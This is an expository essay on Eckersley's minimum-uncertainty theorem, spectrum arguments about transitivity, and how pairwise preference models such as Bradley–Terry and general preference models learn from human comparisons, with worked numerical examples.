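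Eckersley proves this by looking for the table that makes the largest violation probability as small as possible. The last principle ranks xₙ above x₁, so its violation probability is Z(x₁, xₙ). The limits for a chain of outcomes, which follow from the triangle inequality, make this at least 1 minus the sum of the doubts about the other steps. He then argues that, by symmetry, the best table treats all the principles alike, and gives each of the first n − 1 steps the same probability z. The violation probabilities are then

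- 1 − z for each of the first n − 1 principles
- at least 1 − (n − 1)(1 − z) for the last one.

Raising z lowers the first quantity and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. Setting them equal gives n(1 − z) = 1, so z = (n − 1)/n and every violation probability is 1/n. For four worlds, z is 0.75 and all four conditions have a violation probability of 0.25.

A shorter proof counts broken steps, much as the circle test for three outcomes counts true claims. Every total ordering breaks at least one step of the circle, so the average number of broken steps is at least 1. This average equals the sum of the violation probabilities, so at least one of the n probabilities must be 1/n or more. The sum also gives more information than the 1/n limit. For example, if three of four conditions have violation probabilities of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.1, the fourth must have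 a violation probability of at least 0.75.

The same arithmetic applies to valid arguments in general. In *The Logic of Uncertainty*, Edgington (1995) credits Ernest Adams with recognising the importance of the rule that a conclusion's uncertainty can't exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties. In her example, someone is 90% sure that Mary will get a higher mark than John, and 80% sure that John will get a higher mark than Sue. She must then be at least 70% sure that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. If the same figures are about who will beat whom at tennis, they don't limit how sure she can be that Mary will beat Sue, because beating someone at tennis isn't transitive. Eckersley's theorem also depends on transitivity.

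The bound dates back at least to Usiskin (1964), who asked in *Max-Min Probabilities in the Voting Paradox* how large a share of voters could support each link of a cycle of n candidates. The answer is (n − 1)/n, which leaves 1/n against each link. We reach it by starting the cycle at each candidate in turn and giving each of the n resulting orderings a probability of 1/n. Each ordering breaks only the link from its last candidate back to its first.

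Usiskin also considered options whose random utilities are independent. The highest share then falls from 3/4 to 2/3 for four options and from 0.9 to about 0.73 for ten, and it stays below 3/4 for any number of options. So a system whose uncertainty about each outcome's score is independent of the others always has a doubt of more than 1/4 about at least one step. Reducing that doubt to 1/n requires correlated beliefs about different outcomes.

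Eckersley writes every step of the circle as "at least as good". Taken literally, these steps don't contradict each other, because a ranking that treats all the outcomes as equally good satisfies them all. A contradiction requires at least one step to be strict, meaning "better than". In the population theorem, that step is Egalitarian Dominance.

Ties cause a smaller distortion. Eckersley enters a tie as 0.5, so it counts as half a violation even if the principle allows ties. Ranking by total welfare makes Worlds 2 and 3 equal at 200 million, which satisfies Inequality Aversion, but the table still shows a violation probability of 0.5. The 1/n limit still holds under this convention, because an ordering with ties either ranks everything equal, which counts as n/2 violations, or reverses at least one step outright.

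The theorem also covers only coherent tables, so it puts no limit on what a trained network can output.

### Uneven mixtures

Any mixture of the rotations makes the violation probabilities add up to exactly 1, the lowest total logically possible. The table gives three examples for the four worlds. The second is for someone mostly convinced by Huemer's defence of the Repugnant Conclusion.

| Ordering, best first | Condition it breaks | Even mixture | Mostly convinced by Huemer | One ordering for certain |
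|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-3-2-1 | Quality | 0.25 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 2-1-4-3 | Inequality Aversion | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1-4-3-2 | Dominance Addition | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 3-2-1-4 | Egalitarian Dominance | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The last column contains no uncertainty. Eckersley calls his result a minimum uncertainty theorem, but it forces violations of the principles, not necessarily uncertainty. An ordinary utility function satisfies the theorem by violating Quality with certainty. The theorem forces uncertainty only on someone who refuses to give up any principle completely. Her violation probabilities are then all below 1, and since they add up to at least 1, at least two of them must be above zero. This matches the result for partial orderings.

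Eckersley concludes that designers of high-stakes systems should avoid total orderings, which he likens to a "type error" in a program. This conclusion depends on both the theorem and the premise that nobody is yet entitled to drop one of the principles. Eckersley argues for that premise, but someone who finds Huemer's proof convincing will reject it.

The proof gives no reason to prefer the even mixture either. An even split minimises the largest violation probability, which is the right goal only if violating any principle is equally bad. The even mixture gives a probability of 0.25 to the ordering 3-2-1-4, which ranks 100 million people at level 2 above the same number at level 3. Hardly anyone would give that ranking a one in four chance of being right. Eckersley wants to spread doubt so that a system doesn't sacrifice the same aim every time. That is a reason to keep some doubt about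 several principles, but not to doubt them all equally.

Eckersley suggests, as further work, giving each principle a weight, measuring how badly an action violates it, and reconstructing the theorems on that basis. Adding weights to the counting proof is easy. Let vᵢ be the violation probability of principle i and wᵢ the seriousness of violating it. To make the largest product wᵢvᵢ as small as possible, we make each vᵢ proportional to 1/wᵢ, and the limit becomes

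1 / (1/w₁ + 1/w₂ + … + 1/wₙ)

With a weight of 10 for Egalitarian Dominance and 1 for each of the other three principles, the limit is about 0.32. The violation probability is then about 0.03 for Egalitarian Dominance and about 0.32 for each of the others.

Minimising the sum of the products instead of the largest product puts the whole violation on the principle with the lowest weight, which brings back a total ordering that gives up one principle. A designer therefore has to justify the choice between the two criteria as well as the weights. Measuring how badly an action violates a principle is harder, because the counting proof shows only that every ordering breaks some step, not how badly.

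He also suggests treating learned comparisons as too sparse and unstable to commit the system to any overall ordering. Avoiding cycles would then be an aspiration, and the system might need to keep records and to "regret" past actions that no longer look best. Neither theorem covers that case, since both assume transitivity.

Later AI papers cite Eckersley for his general position. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes his account of the impossibility results, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists him among the critics of treating human values as preferences to be optimised. The work closest to the bounds themselves is in philosophy and concerns arguments with much longer circles.

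### Spectrum arguments

The limit weakens as the circle grows. A circle of 100 steps allows 99% confidence in every step, which matters for the spectrum arguments that the philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin have used against transitivity. Pummer (2017), in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, discusses one about pain. A pain slightly less intense than torture but lasting far longer seems worse than two years of torture. A third pain, slightly milder and much longer than the second, seems worse still. After enough steps, the pain is no stronger than a mild hangnail but lasts for an immense time, and by transitivity it is worse than the two years of torture. Most people find that very hard to believe. Temkin thinks the conflict gives strong reason to reject transitivity, but he also sees strong reason to keep it and doesn't say which we should do.

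Suppose the sequence has 100 pains. The 99 comparisons between neighbours, plus the judgement that the torture is worse than the hangnail, form a circle of 100 steps. Someone can be 99% sure of each step and completely sure of transitivity if she thinks that exactly one step is wrong and has no idea which, just as she can be 99% sure that any given ticket will lose in a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner. Edgington uses a lottery with a million tickets to show that nearly certain premises can lead to a certainly false conclusion only if there are many of them. This reply therefore doesn't work against the population theorem, because the theorem has four steps and nobody can coherently be more than 75% sure of every one.

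*Intransitivity Is Invisible*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, goes further and argues that when moral intuitions seem to form a circle, the best explanation is that one of them is mistaken. The post holds that this is so even if the moral truth contains circles, because our moral judgement is too unreliable to tell a real circle from an accidental one.

A defender of the spectrum argument can answer that people reach all 99 comparisons together, by applying one general principle. The principle is that a long enough increase in duration always outweighs a slight drop in intensity. The person with the lottery-like credences is 99% sure of each instance, but she is also 99% sure that the principle fails somewhere, because the mistake could equally be in any of 100 judgements and 99 of them are instances of the principle. If we treat those 99 as one claim, the circle contains only two claims,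 the principle and the judgement about the hangnail. Their violation probabilities must add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. Anyone who is 90% sure of both claims is therefore in conflict with transitivity, however many steps there are.

The n in Eckersley's theorem is therefore the number of steps, not principles, and 1/n is a bound on the doubt about single instances. A general principle is at least as doubtful as its most doubtful instance, and may be far more so. This is also true of the population conditions. For example, a 0.15 probability that Inequality Aversion is violated for Worlds 2 and 3 does not determine how likely it is to fail for some other pair of worlds.

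To keep transitivity, then, we need a reason to doubt the general principle or to accept the conclusion about the hangnail. Pummer argues that giving up transitivity wouldn't avoid that conclusion. If duration can outweigh a slight drop in intensity, it is hard to deny that whenever a pain is worse than two years of torture, some slightly milder and much longer pain is too. Fifty years of torture is clearly worse than two, so applying this related principle repeatedly leads to the conclusion that the hangnail is also worse than two years of torture. This argument doesn't rely on transitivity, because it compares each pain directly with the two years of torture. Pummer concludes that the spectrum argument gives at most a weak reason to reject transitivity.

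*Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?* (Thomas 2021) explains how the general principle could be false while every instance looks right. Say that one pleasure outdoes another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and has a greater total intensity. In a series of pleasures running from ecstatic to barely noticeable, each twice as long as the one before and slightly less intense, each pleasure outdoes the one before it except where ecstasy ends, and the word "ecstatic" is too vague to settle where that is. The claim that a given pleasure outdoes the one before it is true on nearly all ways of making the word precise, but no way of making it precise makes all these claims true. If we rank the pleasures by length of ecstasy, and by total intensity where that is equal, each possible boundary gives a different rotation of the circle.

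Hájek and Rabinowicz give a similar answer to Parfit's version about populations, in which each population is much larger than the last but slightly worse off. They call one population "almost better" than another if nearly all the preference orderings a person may reasonably hold rank it higher. This relation can form a cycle even though each of those orderings is transitive. Their fractions are shares of these orderings, not probabilities that an ordering is correct, but the same limits apply.

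Not everyone who accepts transitivity can be highly confident in every step. Suppose someone believes there is an ideal compromise between intensity and duration, with pleasures getting steadily worse on either side of it, and is unsure only where it lies. To be 99% sure that the last pleasure in the series is better than the one before it, she must be 99% sure that the ideal is at the very end. But then she must be just as sure that the last pleasure is better than the first, which is the conclusion she wanted to avoid. Thomas discusses this objection, which applies the median voter theorem from the study of elections. He replies that the intuitions behind spectrum arguments don't suggest a single best point on a line, and that a circular arrangement of the pleasures fits those intuitions more naturally.

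## Training the function on human comparisons

Eckersley expects that Z will often be a machine-learning model trained on human guidance, ideally from many people judging many real or hypothetical situations. The designer chooses pairs of outcomes, asks people which in each pair is better, fits a model that outputs a probability, and applies the model to pairs that nobody has judged.

Developers of language models already do something close to this, as Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) describe in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*. A language model writes two answers to the same request, and an annotator picks the better one. Developers train a second network, called a reward model, on many of these choices so that it learns to score answers. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that score well, and usually repeat the cycle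 with new judgements. The outcomes being compared are pieces of text, so results from this field apply to hospital budgets or populations only by analogy.

### The log loss

Fitting requires a measure of how bad a prediction is. The usual one is the log loss, minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the outcome the person chose. The loss is 0.11 if the model gave that outcome a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gave 0.1.

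Suppose people choose a over b with frequency p, and the model outputs z for Z(a, b). The average loss on this pair is

L(z) = −p log z − (1 − p) log(1 − z)

The slope of L is −p/z + (1 − p)/(1 − z), which is negative when z is below p and positive when z is above p, so the loss is lowest at z = p. The best output for a pair is its choice probability, the share of people who pick the first outcome. If 70 of 100 people prefer dialysis to hip replacements, an output of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.611, compared with 0.693 for 0.5 and 0.765 for 0.9. Dumoulin and colleagues show that the amount by which the average loss exceeds its minimum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between people's choices and the model's predictions. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero only if they are the same. It does not follow from a choice probability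 of 0.7 that dialysis has a 0.7 probability of being better.

The result assumes that the model can set its output for each pair freely and that several people judge each pair. With a single judgement, p is 0 or 1, and such a model would return that answer. Estimating each pair separately also takes many judgements. A hundred outcomes make 4,950 pairs, so 100 answers per pair would require 495,000 judgements, and an estimated share of 0.7 would still have a standard error of almost 0.05.

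Errors of that size can make a coherent table look incoherent. The hospital table, with Z(A, B) = 0.7, Z(B, C) = 0.8 and Z(A, C) = 0.5, has a circular sum of 2, which is exactly the limit. If 100 people judged each pair, chance would push the observed sum above 2 nearly half the time. Designers therefore need a model that connects the pairs, so that judgements about some improve the estimates for others.

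### One score per outcome

The Bradley–Terry model connects the pairs by giving each outcome a score s:

Z(a, b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(a) − s(b)))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of three points gives 0.95. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the model to a 1929 paper by Zermelo. Bradley and Terry formalised the model in 1952. A table of probabilities for every pair of 100 outcomes has 4,950 free entries, but the model has only 99 free numbers, because adding the same number to every score changes none of the probabilities. In a reward model, a network computes the score from a description, so it can also score outcomes that nobody has judged.

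Every Bradley–Terry table is coherent because the model is a random utility model. If we add to each score an independent random amount drawn from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the formula gives the probability that a's total is higher than b's.

But most coherent tables are not Bradley–Terry tables. In this model, odds multiply along a chain. The hospital table has odds of 7 to 3 for A over B and 4 to 1 for B over C, so the odds for A over C would have to be 28 to 3, a probability of 0.90, but the table has 0.5. Equivalently, multiplying the probabilities round the circle gives the same product in both directions for a Bradley–Terry table. For the hospital table, the products are 0.28 and 0.03.

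Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that data always fit the model if the winner and loser of each comparison are drawn independently from two pools. An outcome's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its share of the winners to its share of the losers. Suppose dialysis makes up 40% of the winners and 10% of the losers, while hip replacements make up 20% of each. The scores are log 4 and 0, so the model gives dialysis a probability of 0.8 of beating hip replacements. This matches the data, because dialysis beats hip replacements in 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% of all comparisons and loses to them in 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%.

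Conversely, any pairwise probabilities that fit a Bradley–Terry model could have come from two such pools. Developers can deliberately make the draws independent, for example by having one program write good answers and another write bad ones. The 0.8 then depends on how they filled the pools, and perhaps nobody ever weighed dialysis against hip replacements. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the model may not fit if someone made each winning answer by editing the losing one, because the draws are then clearly not independent.

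### Fitting data that the model cannot represent

Training still gives an answer when the data do not fit the Bradley–Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues prove that minimising the log loss finds the Bradley–Terry table with the smallest average KL divergence from the true choice probabilities. They call this table the KL projection of the data. The average weights each pair by its share of the comparisons, so the designer's choice of questions affects the result.

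The hospital table shows how large this effect can be. If there are so many judgements that chance errors vanish, the fitted probabilities depend on how often people compare A with C, with the remaining comparisons split equally between the other two pairs.

| | Z(A, B) | Z(B, C) | Z(A, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True choice probabilities | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Fit if A–C is a third of the comparisons | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
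| Fit if A–C is a tenth of the comparisons | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Fit if nobody compares A with C | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

People are evenly split between A and C in every row, but the model gives A an advantage that grows from 0.67 to 0.90 as the designer asks about the pair less often. In the last row, the designer cannot detect this problem from the log loss, because the model fits every pair in the data perfectly.

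Fitting the model to Condorcet's cycle, in which people choose A over B, B over C and C over A with probability 2/3 each, loses even more information. If people compare the three pairs equally often, each outcome wins half of its comparisons. At the best fit, each outcome's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, so the three scores are equal and the model gives 0.5 for every pair. People who chose by tossing a coin would produce the same model. The average loss is 0.693, compared with 0.637 for a model that could represent the cycle, and more data does not reduce the difference.

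Pukdee and colleagues also tested the projection on artificial data. They started from probabilities that fit a Bradley–Terry model, then altered them so that they no longer fit but had the same projection. Models trained on each version approached the same scores, so checking only whether the scores had settled would not reveal the difference in error. With 128 comparisons, the average error in the pairwise probabilities was 6.9 percentage points for the original version and 10.2 for the altered one. With 131,072 comparisons, the errors were 2.8 and 6.6.

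### Which pairs to compare

Fang and colleagues point out that comparisons can give an overall ranking only if they are connected, meaning that a chain of compared pairs links any two outcomes. Suppose judges compare dialysis only with hip replacements, and vaccination only with a new ambulance service. The designer could add ten points to the scores of both dialysis and hip replacements without changing how well the function fits the data, so the designer can't learn from these data how dialysis ranks against vaccination.

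When a network computes the scores, connection is a matter of degree. For any two score functions the network could learn, Pukdee and colleagues divide the functions' disagreement about the training pairs by their disagreement about the outcomes the designer cares about. They define the connectivity of the data as the lowest such ratio. If it is low, two functions can fit the training comparisons almost equally well and still rank other outcomes very differently. Halving the connectivity doubles the paper's upper limit on the error in score differences.

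The size of the true score differences, or margins, also matters, because an error smaller than the margin can't reverse the predicted winner. In an experiment with 16 artificial items, Pukdee and colleagues spread the scores out evenly without changing the ranking. With few comparisons, this raised accuracy substantially, mostly on the pairs whose scores had been closest. The advantage shrank as the number of comparisons grew. In another experiment, they drew the losing items almost entirely from either the lowest-scoring or the highest-scoring items. Both extremes gave low connectivity and poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy.

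They then trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a collection of general requests to chatbots.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

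SHP has the smallest margins but does better than the two datasets above it, which concentrate on safety and have much lower connectivity to the test. Connectivity therefore seems to explain something that margins don't. But there are only four datasets, and PKU-SafeRLHF is slightly more accurate than HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of its connectivity. The test labels also came from another reward model, so accuracy measures agreement with that model and not directly with people.

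The paper recommends collecting data with large margins and good connectivity, which is sensible if the goal is to learn which outcome ranks higher. But the pairs that divide people are among the most important for an uncertain ordering, and a designer who avoided small margins would train Z mainly on pairs on which most people agree.

How people see an outcome can also affect several answers at once. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026) simulate this in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, with an imaginary Alice who compares room temperatures while draughts disturb her impressions. Each temperature has its own disturbance, which recurs in every comparison involving that temperature. A model that treated the errors in her 80 answers as independent fitted the disturbances as part of her real tastes, and its estimates had far too little uncertainty. A misleading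 description of the vaccination programme would cause the same problem, and asking more people to read the same description would not fix it.

### Models that can represent cycles

The most flexible choice is a network that takes both outcomes as input and outputs a probability. Its outputs aren't guaranteed to be consistent with each other. Swapping the two outcomes may even change the result, though averaging over both orders corrects that. Benavoli and Azzimonti note that such a network has to learn regularities like transitivity from examples, which requires a lot of data. Comparing K candidates with one another also takes on the order of K² runs of the network.

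The general preference model avoids most of that cost. It gives each outcome a list of numbers v, and computes the log odds of a over b as

s(a, b) = v(a)ᵀ W v(b)

where W is a skew-symmetric matrix, which means that s(b, a) = −s(a, b) and the two directions always add up to 1. With two numbers per outcome, we can picture the outcomes as points on a circle. The log odds are then k times the sine of the angle between two points, where k is a strength that the model learns, and each outcome beats those in the half-circle on one side of it.

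Three evenly spaced outcomes form a cycle. If k is 0.80, each beats the next with probability 2/3, which gives Condorcet's coherent table. If k is 2.54, the probability is 0.9 and the table is incoherent, but nothing in the formula distinguishes the two cases.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a different weakness, which they set out in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*. Suppose a fourth outcome beats all three members of the cycle. They would have to lie within half of the circle, where no cycle can fit. Longer lists of numbers make room for some such cases, but for any fixed length there are cycles that leave no room. Huang and colleagues therefore add ordinary scores to the general preference model:

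s(a, b) = r(a) − r(b) + v(a)ᵀ W v(b)

The scores r represent the transitive part of the preferences, and the remaining term represents the cyclic part. In the hospital table, the log odds are 0.85 for A over B, 1.39 for B over C and 0 for C over A. Scores of 0.28 for A, 0.18 for B and −0.46 for C reproduce all three if 0.74 is added to each difference in scores. The combined model can therefore represent the hospital table exactly, but it can represent incoherent tables just as easily.

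Huang and colleagues first tested the combined model on artificial preferences, in which one answer beat three others that formed a cycle. The combined model found the best answer sooner than a general preference model with four numbers per answer, and ended with higher accuracy. The gains were small on RewardBench 2, where a model picks the best of four answers. With Gemma-2B-it as the underlying language model, Bradley–Terry scored 55.9%, the best general preference model 56.4% and the combined model 57.6%. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the scores were 70.1%, 70.1% and 71.0%.

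These results are weak evidence that cycles matter in such data. With Llama, the general preference model did no better than Bradley–Terry, and removing one constraint from a version of the combined model raised its score from 70.7% to 71.3%, a change almost as large as the gain over Bradley–Terry. The theory also requires the vectors to average zero, but in the Gemma model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), so the "cyclic" part probably captured some of the ranking. Finally, the benchmark checks only which answer comes first, so a model can score well even if its probabilities are badly wrong.

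### Models that are always coherent

A designer can guarantee coherence by learning a probability distribution over utility functions, called a random utility model, and computing every pairwise probability from it.

Benavoli and Azzimonti use a Gaussian process for this. It is a distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to get similar values, and the values at any set of points follow a joint normal distribution. In the simplest version, people's answers rule out the functions that contradict them. Z(a, b) is then the probability that a function drawn from those that remain gives higher utility to a than to b.

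In one of their examples, Alice judges 19 pairs of temperatures between 10 and 25 degrees Celsius, none of which includes 18. The model then gives a probability of about 0.5 that she prefers 20 to 18. After 40 judgements this probability is close to 1, although she has still never compared the two directly. It expresses uncertainty about her ordering, so it moves towards 0 or 1 as evidence accumulates, whereas a choice probability of 0.7 stays at 0.7 however many people answer.

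The simplest version fails if Alice's answers form a cycle, because no utility function fits them all. Another version assumes that she makes mistakes, more often when two utilities are close. It can handle a cycle but treats it as error. A designer therefore needs more than coherence, because a coherent model may still be unable to represent what people choose. For instance, a joint normal distribution over utilities cannot represent the hospital table. It gives a probability above 0.5 only to the outcome in each pair with the higher average utility, and those averages can't form a cycle.

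A mixture of Bradley–Terry models can represent the hospital table almost exactly. Each part of the mixture has its own scores and a weight, and Z is the weighted average of the parts' predictions. For the hospital table, one part has weight 0.5 and scores of 10, 5 and 0 for A, B and C. The parts for B-C-A and C-A-B have weights of 0.3 and 0.2, and assign the same three scores in those orders. This mixture matches every entry of the table to within 0.01. With enough parts and wide enough gaps between scores, a mixture can approximate any coherent table. But Fang and colleagues warn that such mixtures are very hard to analyse, and pairwise data often cannot determine the parts, because different distributions over orderings can give the same table.

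*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead gives each answer a separate probability distribution over ratings from 1 to 9. The probability of each rating comes directly from the probability that a language model assigns to that digit. The probability that one answer is better than another is the chance that a rating drawn from its distribution is higher than one drawn independently from the other's. The continuous version reduces to Bradley–Terry when every distribution has the same Gumbel shape.

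Independent ratings keep the table coherent if ties count half for each side, but they can't produce the hospital table. Suppose there are three draws, one for each of the orderings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, and the highest number across all three belongs to A. Because the ratings are independent, A can also have this number when B and C have their values from the C-A-B draw, where C is above B. The result is A-C-B, which has probability zero in the hospital table. The same argument works if the highest number belongs to B or C.

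The method did better than its predecessors on the paper's benchmarks. Replacing it with the Bradley–Terry loss on the same 32-billion-parameter model lowered the results by 1.1% to 2.1%. The paper also measures calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The average gap between the two was 26.7% before training and 10.6% after it, and fell to 5.2% when the training data included labels of good, normal or bad. This test covered only the sorting of answers into those three classes, so it doesn't show that the pairwise probabilities are calibrated. The paper's system reduces each distribution to an average rating when it is used, and averages form a total ordering again, so a designer who wanted an uncertain ordering would have to keep the distributions.

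| Model | Can represent the hospital table | Always coherent |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | no | yes |
| Independent ratings | no | yes, if ties count half |
| Gaussian process over utilities | not if the utilities are jointly normal | yes |
| Mixture of Bradley–Terry models | as closely as required | yes |
| Network that reads both outcomes | yes | no |
| General preference model | yes, with enough numbers per outcome | no |
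| Scores plus a cyclic part | yes | no |

### Ties and "don't know"

The usual log loss assumes that everyone picks a winner. The simplest way to include ties is to count each as half a win for both sides, which agrees with Eckersley's convention. If 60 people choose dialysis, 20 choose hip replacements and 20 call it a tie, Z is 0.7, the same as for a 70–30 split without ties. Rao and Kupper in 1967 and Davidson in 1970 extended Bradley–Terry to predict ties as a separate answer, which distinguishes these two cases.

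The ordinal rating model leaves ties out of its formula, so two answers that both certainly deserve a 5 each get a probability of zero of ranking above the other. To turn its output into Z, a designer has to add half the probability of a tie.

Benavoli and Azzimonti treat "no noticeable difference" as evidence about utility. If Alice can't tell 15 degrees from 19, her utilities for them differ by no more than some threshold. Recording her answer as a missing judgement would lose this information. Being unable to tell two options apart isn't a transitive relation, because several unnoticeable differences can add up to one she notices.

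We need a different model for someone who is torn between two aims. Benavoli and Azzimonti suppose that Alice has several utility functions, one for each aim, and calls one option better only if it is better on all of them. If the functions rank the options differently, she reports a conflict. This is close to what Eckersley wanted when he objected to treating every such answer as a sign of ignorance or near-equality.

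The version that allows for mistakes doesn't completely separate dilemmas from ties. Suppose the model gives dialysis a 0.9 chance of looking better for saving lives and a 0.1 chance of looking better for relieving pain. The probability of a conflict is then 1 − 0.09 − 0.09 = 0.82. But if the two programmes are exactly equal on both aims, each chance is 0.5 and so is the probability of a conflict, which means half of the answers about them would look like dilemmas.

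A person who answers "I don't know" may also lack facts, such as how long dialysis patients live. Offering separate answers for "equally good", "torn" and "I need more information" would let the designer model each one differently, or easily merge them later. If all three are recorded as "I don't know", the designer can't separate them afterwards.

### Unfamiliar pairs and sparse data

The function is trained to predict comparisons that nobody has made. A Bradley–Terry reward model gives a definite number for every such comparison and has no separate way to show that the two outcomes are unlike anything in its data. A Gaussian process can show this because its utilities return to their starting distribution far from the data, so two wholly unfamiliar outcomes each have a probability of about 0.5 of being preferred. Its predictions still depend on which inputs are treated as similar, and similarity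 is much easier to define for temperatures than for populations.

More varied training data also helps. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports that its method scored 64.3% on a test of role-playing conversations after training on 31,000 role-play examples. Adding another 31,000 comparisons from general conversation raised the score to 68.1%. The same addition raised a Bradley–Terry model's score from 63.5% to 66.3%.

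As a fallback, Eckersley suggests treating learned comparisons as too sparse and unstable to imply any overall ordering. This is partly because it may be computationally inconvenient for a system to produce a distribution over total orderings at every moment, or even to sample from one.

The computational reason is weaker for some of these models than for others. Sampling an ordering from a Bradley–Terry mixture is easy, since it only requires picking a part according to its weight, adding Gumbel noise to its scores and sorting them. An exact Gaussian process is slower because its computation time grows with the cube of the number of training examples, although approximations reduce this considerably. A network that takes both outcomes as input has no distribution over orderings to sample from.

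Sparse data is a stronger reason. If people prefer A to B with probability 0.7 and B to C with probability 0.8, and nobody has compared A with C, coherence allows Z(A, C) to be anything from 0.5 to 1. The Bradley–Terry model gives 0.90 because of its formula, but the hospital table's 0.5 fits the same two observations equally well. A cautious designer could report the whole range, or ask people to compare A with C before the system has to choose between them.

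## Whether a share of votes is a probability of being better

Suppose a designer trains a function on people's choices between hospital programmes, and it returns 0.7 for dialysis over hip replacements. That number could mean any of these:

- 70% of people prefer dialysis.
- One person, asked many times, picks dialysis 70% of the time.
- The evidence supports a credence of 0.7 that the dialysis outcome is better.

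Eckersley defines Z as a credence. Ordinary training gives a choice probability, because the log loss is lowest when the output equals the share of answers that favour dialysis. A public split between firm opinions and a public of people who each waver can produce the same share, but that share is not the probability that dialysis is better.

### Ten judges

Turning votes into a credence takes extra assumptions. Say that ten people compare the two programmes and seven choose dialysis. Assume that one programme really is better (which some philosophers would deny), that each judge identifies it with the same known probability q, and that the judges make their mistakes independently. Assume also that before the vote each programme was equally likely to be the better one. By Bayes' rule, each vote for dialysis multiplies the odds that dialysis is better by q/(1 − q), and each vote against divides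 them by the same amount. Three votes on each side cancel, which leaves four:

odds that dialysis is better = (q / (1 − q))⁴

If each judge is right 70% of the time, the odds are about 30 to 1, a credence of 0.97. If each is right 55% of the time, the odds are about 2.2 to 1, a credence of 0.69. The table adds other accuracies and a larger vote, with dialysis getting 70% of the votes in every cell.

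| Accuracy of each judge | Credence after 7 votes of 10 | Credence after 70 votes of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.0003 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.9997 |
| 0.60 | 0.84 | over 0.9999 |
| 0.70 | 0.97 | over 0.9999 |

Under these assumptions the credence depends on the margin in votes, not on the share, so a vote of 52 to 48 supports the same credence as 7 to 3. In a large vote, the share measures the judges' accuracy. If thousands of independent judges are each right 70% of the time, about 70% of them will choose the better programme. A designer who sees a stable share of 0.7, and trusts the judges to do better than chance, should therefore be almost certain that dialysis is better. An output of 0.7 would be right for a single judge with an accuracy of 0.7. For ten judges split 7 to 3, it would be right only if their accuracy were about 0.55.

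We rarely know how accurate the judges are. If accuracies of 0.7 and 0.55 are equally likely beforehand, the 7–3 vote supports a credence of 0.84 that the favored option is better. This is slightly above the midpoint of 0.97 and 0.69, the credences for each accuracy alone, because more accurate judges are more likely to produce a lopsided vote.

Shared mistakes matter more. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a misleading description of the programmes has reversed everyone's judgement, so that each judge has a 70% chance of choosing the worse one. The credence after a 7–3 vote then falls from 0.97 to 0.78. A thousand more judges who read the same description could not raise it above 0.8, because a misleading description would also produce a large majority for dialysis if dialysis were worse.

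The calculation does not apply if the judges are answering different questions. Perhaps seven of them fear kidney failure and three have bad hips, and each correctly reports which programme would be better for her. The 0.7 is then the share of the group for whom one programme is better, and a larger survey would only measure that share more precisely.

### Hidden context and Borda scores

Standard training discards the information needed to tell these situations apart. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is not an input to the model. This includes who the annotator is, which instructions she followed, and whatever causes her mistakes.

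In one published example, a company trains a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. It asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users come from richer families and each lose 1 unit of utility by reading about the grant, while the other 20% each gain 20 units. Showing the information gives users an average gain of 3.2 units, but 80% of them say they don't want it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

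If the poorer students gained only 2 units each, the average user would lose 0.4, but everyone would still give the same answers, so comparisons cannot show whether the information does more good than harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with hidden context, no deterministic learning method can always recover the ranking by average utility, even from unlimited comparisons.

They also show that if people compare every pair of options equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks options by Borda score, which is an option's average probability of beating the others. At the best fit, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, so an option that won more comparisons must have a higher score in the model.

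Borda scores can disagree with the majority. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers P-Q-R (best first) and 40% rank them Q-R-P. P beats each of the others with probability 0.6, so its Borda score is 0.6. Q beats P with probability 0.4 and always beats R, so its score is (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7. The trained model puts Q first, although most annotators prefer P to both alternatives. If P's supporters care much more about the result than the other annotators do, P also has the highest average utility.

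The same example shows why annotators may have an incentive to misreport. If slightly more than a third of P's supporters falsely claim that R is better than Q, Q's Borda score drops below 0.6 and P comes first. Annotators have this incentive only if they care what the model learns, which is more likely for a chatbot's users or citizens asked about a hospital budget than for contractors paid by the hour.

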